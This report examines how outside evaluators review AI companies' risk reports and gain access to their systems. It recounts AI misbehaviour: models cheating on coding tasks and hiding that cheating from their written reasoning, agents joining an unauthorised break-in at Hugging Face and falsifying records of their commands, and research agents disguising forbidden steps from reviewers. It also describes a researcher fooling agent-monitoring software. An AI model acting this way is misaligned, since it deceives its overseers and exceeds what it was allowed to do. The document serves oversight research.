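METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again saw the full text, including five passages withheld from the public, and a draft of the internal review. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR again accepted the report's conclusion but was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

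METR's doubts came from misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. METR found that Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long software tasks, probably over twice as often as its predecessor, though METR concedes the comparison was not rigorous. If Anthropic's tests had missed mild misbehaviour, they could also have missed worse. METR also expected the model to recognise many of Anthropic's invented scenarios as artificial.

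Anthropic told METR privately, on its own initiative, that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

Anthropic revised the report within three weeks of first sharing it, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. One of the dropped issues was that Anthropic's argument dealt mostly with misalignment from reinforcement learning, though earlier stages of training might also cause it. METR had to submit its review to Anthropic before publishing, and the company could veto it. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

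### The survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report also covered automated research, because AI that can do research without people might speed up the development of dangerous technology, including more powerful AI. The company concluded that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It based this conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of its tests of independent work.

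Anthropic's most important question to the 16 people it surveyed was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic messaged those five people directly to clarify what they had meant, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

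For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided the survey questions, a summary of its follow-up, an internal review and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. It also told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question, which may be true, but it had counted the missing answer as a no. The accurate result was that 15 people thought the chance was below 50% and one had not said.

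METR had made the same mistake two months earlier. In its March review, it wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones, apparently because it had only Anthropic's summary to work from.

The design of the question was a bigger problem than the missing answer. The most reassuring option available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 0.1% would both have ticked that box, so even a sample much larger than 16 would not have shown that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

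The wording also encouraged reassuring answers. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, a stricter level of Anthropic's safety rules, and staff read in the first sentence that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it would have missed anyone who misread the question and understated the risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

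METR also found two gaps in the argument. Anthropic had treated research on AI as an early warning for every other field without explaining why. It had also considered only full automation, though progress could still become dangerously fast if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

METR published two versions of this review. METR (2026) recommends the original, which includes the miscount, because it covers the report as Anthropic first issued it. The updated version leaves out the miscount and a smaller complaint, because METR expected Anthropic to correct both. The smaller complaint was that Anthropic had dropped the word "modest" when describing the tool improvements.

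### Why a bad argument for a true conclusion matters

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and in months of public use nobody had credibly reported the model doing so in any dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence.

A weak test tends to give a reassuring result whether or not the model is safe. Suppose that, before the survey, there is a 10% chance that a model can automate research. If 90% of harmless models and 60% of dangerous ones would pass the survey, a pass lowers that chance only to about 7%. With a better survey, which only 5% of dangerous models would pass, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. Anthropic could be right about Opus 4.6 with either survey, but if it used the weak one on every new model, the first dangerous model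 would probably pass too.

A flawed method that gave a correct result by luck, as Fermi's did with his first figure for carbon, may give a wrong one next time. Anthropic itself expected assessments like its survey to become "substantially more ambiguous in the future".

The record of public use that helped support the conclusion would not exist for a model that the company uses only internally, such as Model 2. METR spent more than seven weeks on its review before submitting it to Anthropic, and by then the company had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

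### Four companies at once

The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes METR's largest review, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the AI agents they were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential facts could be published, and then wrote the public report. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down.

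The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on METR's reviews of Anthropic. But until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could leave the pilot without the public learning of it, for example because it disliked its private report. All four named companies stayed, but the public cannot tell whether others joined and then left, because AI assessments have no equivalent of the FDA's register of drug trials.

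Companies could also remove or anonymise confidential information about themselves. METR promised to tell readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits this judgment was subjective. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without any note in the text.

METR also wrote that its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it challenged relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary caution, but it biases a report if the author is less strict with weak claims that flatter the company. One reader commented under the summary that the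 evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR stands by its conclusions, but its openness about these pressures lets readers discount those conclusions.

The pilot also drew on an exercise in which a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and tested the software that monitors its agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the researcher, playing a misbehaving AI, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes and planning behind the attack. A real model does much of its planning in written reasoning that monitors can check, so METR thought current models would find the same attack very hard.

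### Critics with only the published text

Other critics have no access and depend on what companies publish. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI safely even if it is untrustworthy, compared Anthropic's public disclosures about the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought to its training signal in about 8% of training episodes. Redwood counted this as at least the second independent incident of its kind, which suggests that the company's procedures are too weak to prevent such accidents.

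A Google experiment shows why such accidents matter. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a series of short posts on LessWrong, highlights a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, signs that the model was cheating to earn its reward rose by 26%, while words about cheating became 61% rarer. The model did not mention its cheating in 11.2% of cases at the start and 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the training could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start.

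This supports METR's 2025 objection that a model under such pressure might keep misbehaving and stop writing about it. The run was small and was not used for any model Google sells, so these figures cannot show how much Google's products omit from their reasoning. Cheng also noted that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because no test for it existed yet.

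Readers can also notice slanted presentation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents at length, read the 217-page Argon report. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, he complains that Google compared the model with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always scored better. The clearest case was sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. He could not work out what many of the other scores meant.

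Such critics can help companies more if they see a draft. OpenAI shared a draft of its post about accidentally grading its models' written reasoning during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* appeared about a week after Redwood's staff received the draft, and by then OpenAI had changed its post to address their most important criticisms. A review that takes a week can be useful even when time is short, but Redwood was reviewing a single post, not a report of nearly 200 pages.

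### Who checked the August 2026 report

Anthropic's 186-page August 2026 report covers three dangers, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) lists as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR's published review, a lightweight one by Jurkovic and colleagues, covered only misalignment. No outside reviewer with inside access appears to have published a review of the other two parts, including the one on automated research, where METR had found the February argument inadequate.

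Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports. It had not asked for one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The article also reports that Anthropic had changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them to AI that can stand in for scarce human expertise. Anthropic judged that its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold.

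In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz, who had no special access, criticized Anthropic's entire report. Anthropic had argued that its monitoring would probably reveal a seriously misaligned model. Mowshowitz replied that the company had failed to notice 141,006 occasions when a test mistakenly gave its models internet access, including three when they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered these only when it reviewed its records after the events at OpenAI. Mowshowitz also found places where Anthropic conceded a version of his objection but left its conclusion unchanged.

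But he found several of the later claims about misalignment hard to evaluate as an outsider. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, points to a similar limit. Anthropic admitted that its monitoring did not cover all use of its agents and that there were simple ways to switch the monitoring off. It described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search engines and training data. The blogger considered this reasonable, but it means that only people with inside access can judge how serious the weaknesses are.

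### Counting the errors

The table shows how many issues METR recorded before and after Anthropic responded. METR gives both totals for the October 2025 review. For the other two reviews, the first figure is the sum of the issues METR dropped and those that remained.

| Review | Significant issues, before | Significant issues, after | Minor issues, before | Minor issues, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
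| October 2025 | 6 | 3 | 17 | 9 |
| March 2026 | 8 | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| May 2026 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 36 | 21 |

Most of the 55 issues METR first recorded are disagreements about how much a piece of evidence proves, and some appear twice, since METR criticised the staff survey in both March and May. METR's reviews brought out only three plain misstatements: the answer about training pressure, the missing survey response, and the omitted word "modest".

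The three misstatements found in three reviews cannot be turned into an error rate, because nobody counted how many statements METR checked or how many mistakes it missed. All three reviews covered the same company, which volunteered and may be more careful than its rivals, or just more open. METR also accepted many facts without verifying them, as it did with the survey in March.

A second reviewer would help to estimate how many errors the first one missed. If two reviewers work separately and find A and B errors, with C in common, the total number of errors is roughly A × B / C. For example, if insiders found 20 errors and METR found 10, with 5 in common, the estimated total would be 40. Together they would have found 25, leaving about 15 undiscovered. The true total could be higher, because errors that both reviewers tend to miss would be missing from both lists.

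Anthropic already has two sets of reviewers, its Stress-Testing Team and METR, but it gave METR the team's draft near the start of the first review. Reading the draft probably improved METR's work, but it meant the two lists of findings were no longer independent. To make the estimate possible, Anthropic would only have to withhold the internal review until METR had written down its own findings.

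## The terms on which OpenAI and Anthropic let evaluators in

METR based its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports mostly on documents the company sent it. Since July 2026, more evaluators have worked inside AI companies' offices, where they can ask for evidence beyond what the companies prepared for them. The companies still decide which evaluators come in, what they see and what they must leave out of their reports.

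### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved, and they spent a total of six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under.

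OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators answered seven set questions. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. It also gave them more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited reasoning.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, though the investigators could always describe the scope and terms of their work. Their private report to OpenAI quoted the models' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty quotations to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. They admit they were sometimes unsure what a passage meant, and in those places readers have to rely on their interpretation. They also changed some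 of the report's emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

The investigators gave the public a much better idea of why the agents acted as they did. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack, some after writing in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified small parts of the record of their own commands.

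The investigators could not examine earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal inquiry or its planned fixes. OpenAI published its own report, which the investigators did not see beforehand and had no mandate to check. Their data also lacked a small part of the agents' activity.

The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI had raised its usage limits for this purpose, so its own models probably did much of the reading. If those models tend to overlook the same things as the agents under investigation, the investigators may have missed those things too.

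OpenAI originally planned only a two-day visit at the end of July. It invited the investigators back twice in August, first to answer questions about how it had put the data together and then to give them a fuller set of transcripts. They learned only on the third visit that a word they had thought referred to a stage of the agents' project was one agent's name. A report written after the first two days would have relied on less complete data and contained at least that mistake.

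### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Wang. The researchers link their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators and their advocacy for safety. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and cites a wider breach of trust.

Both accounts could be true, since a researcher who tells an evaluator something useful about an unreleased model may well be passing on confidential information. From the accounts alone, outsiders cannot tell what the information was, who received it or how much harm it could have done. They also cannot tell whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone who made the same mistake but had never pressed the company on safety. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI punishes staff for talking to evaluators.

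Colleagues who also lack those facts may decide that talking to evaluators is too risky. A company that wants its evaluators to learn from staff therefore needs to say clearly which staff may tell evaluators what.

### The dispute over who controls the findings

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in a September 2026 essay that AI companies bring in outside evaluators and let them publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised evaluators "employee-like access".

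Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also joined. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) summarises the relevant pledge as a promise to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that promise while giving its auditors much less than employee-like access.

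OpenAI and Anthropic privately asked for more control than their public statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. One of the two said that by 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators.

Both companies disputed this account in part. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports. But Reuters had seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A company that decides what counts as confidential can use such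 a clause to block a finding without formally vetoing the report.

The companies' main worry was that evaluators might leak trade secrets to a rival. This is reasonable, because the same few organisations work with several companies, and evaluators can have security failures. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though only for public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

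To prevent leaks, the negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer would make it harder for employees to speak frankly. In its own proposal, published on 14 October, METR asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

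### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. California had just sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

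OpenAI gave each organisation a set task. Apollo is examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and intends to test the company's monitoring again. Transluce will assess OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training.

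| Condition | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four and must approve each Transluce employee |
| Funding | METR took no payment but used free model access | Transluce takes no payment, and METR's policy is to take none; OpenAI pays Transluce's computing costs |
| Access | Broad, but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Limited to what each task needs; no access to internal Slack messages |
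| Freedom to publish | No company veto; Anthropic can redact, and METR can dispute redactions publicly | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Time | About eleven weeks for the first assessment | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |

Anthropic gives these rights only to METR. The company is setting up three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at that level while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. On 5 November, METR published a review of the report's section on automated research, which left the weapons chapter as the only one without a published outside review. Anthropic could therefore stop SecureBio from publishing its review of one of the three dangers the report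 covers.

### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays them

Both companies chose their own evaluators, whereas the American Physical Society set up its own panel to study laser weapons. A company might choose a friendly evaluator or drop one that is too critical. Neither seems to have picked a lenient one so far. METR has criticised Anthropic's arguments repeatedly, and Mowshowitz considers all four of OpenAI's evaluators credible. But the evaluators' independence currently depends on the companies' willingness to invite critics.

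According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison fits only partly, because bank inspectors have legal authority and METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR has more freedom in one respect, since bank inspectors usually keep their findings confidential.

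Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR can meet that standard more easily than most. It accepts no payment for these assessments, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Goodfire's position is harder to judge. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire will publish some findings, but the main readers of its work will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

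Evaluators who take no money still depend on companies for access, as METR admitted in its review of four companies. METR's Hugging Face team also worried that a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and this influenced some of its drafting. A legal duty to admit evaluators would reduce this pressure, because a company could not then respond to criticism by keeping them out.

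### What the evaluators can see

In September, Apollo Research argued that outside testing was meaningful only if evaluators had the same access as employees, but in November it accepted less access. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's pledge, since its announcement cited the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge.

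One of the clearest differences between the two companies is how freely evaluators can talk to staff. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other people.

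People on a list of approved contacts know they may talk, which is useful after the dismissals. But the list works badly for someone who has noticed a problem that managers would prefer to keep quiet, because Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before it can hear the details. Access to Slack would have partly made up for this by letting evaluators look for disagreements among staff without anyone having to come forward.

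Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects readers from gossip that may be wrong, but it also lets OpenAI keep an inconvenient remark out of the report by refusing to confirm it, unless Apollo finds other evidence. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

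OpenAI gives evaluators narrower access than Anthropic does, but that access may go deeper on some questions. OpenAI offers source code, training data and saved versions of models (checkpoints) where an evaluator's task requires them. METR will be able to examine checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and set its own priorities within that run. This partly answers Apollo's complaint that outsiders usually see only a finished model. At Anthropic, METR can look across much more of the company but cannot see model architecture. Architecture could matter for safety as well as to competitors, because a different design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

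An evaluator with broad access can find problems that nobody thought to ask about, and one with all the records of a single training run can check a specific claim thoroughly. Combining the agreements could be useful, but so far neither company has offered one evaluator both kinds of access.

### Publishing a conclusion without the evidence

On 5 November, METR published its first large assessment from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR held about fifteen interviews and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised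 if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic had announced in October that it could require only narrowly defined redactions, but for this assessment it could remove any non-public information. METR had started work on 12 August, two months before the announcement, so the parties may have agreed these terms before then.

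The missing evidence matters because METR's estimate depends heavily on judgement. One analysis put the speed-up on a benchmark index at 1.9 times, but other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to put it together. Outside scientists could have helped most with this kind of evidence.

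Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) made the general case for publishing evidence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify, so investigators should mainly produce evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Outside scientists could then form their own views, and companies could learn safety methods from one another. Readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, which matters more when companies choose who evaluates them. She concedes that her own team did not publish the prompts or code behind its Hugging Face report.

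Anthropic's objection is strongest on this subject, because a detailed account of how one company sped up its research could help others do the same. METR made the redactions less harmful by listing the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but still have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

A partly redacted report can still correct a company's public account. Anthropic had written in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that it had already passed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement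 was not false, since the company thought its estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But people who read only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. METR was able to describe publicly how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack, even though one of the models was internal. It could not have published that part of its report under Transluce's terms.

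Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can also take disputes there. This lets it appeal above the managers it deals with, an option Roy Woodruff lacked at Livermore. The committee could act on a serious warning about an internal model, but outside critics couldn't find mistakes in Transluce's analysis or object if the committee did nothing. For released models, Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

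### How long the work takes

METR's assessment at Anthropic lasted about eleven weeks and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, it made as much progress in that time as it previously would have in about 22 weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 while METR was still working. METR published its findings one week after finishing, far faster than a journal would have. Even so, an evaluator who starts a new study for each question will tend to describe a company as it was several models ago.

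Transluce's six weeks begin in early December, and it plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. Apollo's four months would run until about mid-March if they started when OpenAI announced the agreement, and it plans to publish two reports. In a crunch of a few months, evaluators on such a timetable might finish one assessment before the crunch ended, and they would spend the first weeks negotiating access and learning how the company worked.

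Evaluators who already work inside a company and know its staff could respond much faster in a crunch, which may be the best reason to set up permanent arrangements beforehand. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce will describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so readers will at least be able to compare the next agreement with this one.

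## Alignment research done by AI agents

METR's assessment at Anthropic took about eleven weeks. AI agents can produce alignment results much faster. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes 1,601 methods for making models safer, each proposed by an agent that also wrote a short paper about it. At an hour per paper, one person would need 40 working weeks to read them all.

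Nobody needs to read all of the agents' work if a simple test can show whether a method works. Kirchner and Chen's team deliberately chose problems that can be tested this way, but much alignment research can't be. Kirchner works at Anthropic, and Chen was a fellow there.

### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

The team picked ten known failures and a small, publicly downloadable model for each. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in writing before seeing any results. A separate copy of Claude checked the code for rule-breaking. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and shared the score with the other four.

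Each failure had three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. On each benchmark, the team measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They combined these figures with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and nothing on another would score zero, whereas a simple average would give it 45%. The team also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

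| Failure | Gap closed by best method | Human ideas tested | Hours until agents beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | 5 | 0 |
| Deception | 82% | 6 | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 3 | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to help with harm) | 67% | 7 | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 4 | 6.7 |
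| Privacy violation | 57% | None | |
| Power seeking | 41% | 1 | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | 40% | None | |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | None | |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 4 | 7.4 |

The team hid one benchmark per failure from the agents to check that they had not merely learned to pass the tests. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The agents' methods also reduced the bad behaviour in almost every case under Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke it over several turns of conversation. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

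For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. For reward hacking, social bias and power seeking, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

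But the people had one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even if all 150 methods had been equally good, random variation would have put the top score about two and a half standard deviations above the average. The team acknowledges both problems and does not treat this as a direct comparison. A better-matched test compared 30 runs in which agents started from a human idea with 30 in which they chose their own, and found no difference. These agents apparently did not need a person to give them a starting idea on problems with clear scores.

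Chen and colleagues list other limits. Benchmarks only approximate how a model behaves in real use, and they did not check whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning. The method works only on failures that people already know how to measure. Some of the worst failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, so each test of a fix would take far longer than half an hour. Progress on these failures could fall behind progress on capabilities even if agents did all the work.

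### What an outsider would need to repeat it

Outsiders could repeat most of this experiment, because the small models are public and the paper links to its code and benchmarks. The team puts the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost at most $960 per failure, not counting the graphics processors. Repeating only the winning methods would cost much less.

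Outside researchers could not repeat the part most relevant to a crunch, in which a weaker model helped to align a stronger one, because only Anthropic has the stronger model's checkpoint. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for this checkpoint, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best set of roughly 2,400 examples had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agent was optimising the Petri score directly, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent check.

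An outsider would need the agents' transcripts to check the team's figures on cheating. The team caught agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by luck. In other cases, agents copied the format of a benchmark into their training data or disguised a forbidden step from the reviewer. None of the cheating produced a method that the team reported as its best. But the 2.4% counts only the cheating that the team caught, and Opus 4.8, the model that did the research, also decided which suspected cases were real. The paper links to "code and benchmarks", which would not cover the transcripts.

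Two versions of the paper are public. The one on Anthropic's website is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and according to its abstract, the agents preserved the models' general capability. The other version limits the title to "well-characterized" failures and describes capability as "largely" preserved. The main results are the same in both.

### Two papers their judges rejected

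Agents did much worse on questions that had no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was about how a model that analyses tables can detect data unlike what it was built for. An agent running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits and its own graphics processors to write a paper on each. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

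The agents handled all the engineering, including searching the literature, fixing broken servers and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with, but they abandoned these hypotheses after small, weak tests and wrote up the failures as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

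Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, noticed that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal could work. He called this a huge leap. He could also tell how much of the paper repeated earlier work, because he had spent months on the same question. Sending AI-written papers to a conference, the usual alternative, is less reliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances, much as drug companies selectively published their successful trials.

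Nguyen and the other judge were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews, so other specialists can judge whether they were fair, but withheld the detailed logs for the paper that was still unpublished. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate. The team plans to test newer models.

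An expert needed days to grade each paper, so the team studied only two. A company whose agents produced a hundred such papers a week could not find enough experts to grade them. When only the company is working on a question, its own staff know that question best. An outsider could judge the work as well as Nguyen did only after working on the same question independently.

### When many agreeing results are weak evidence

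In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the AI Security Institute suggest why agents might succeed at one kind of research and fail at the other. Borrowing terms from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, they distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. Writing the code for an experiment is crisp, while deciding what the experiment implies about a future model is fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge.

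One paper examines a plan, similar to ones that Joe Carlsmith and others have proposed, in which each generation of agents helps to show that the next is safe. It argues that the plan could fail even if the agents are honest. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so tell the model being tested what the test is for.

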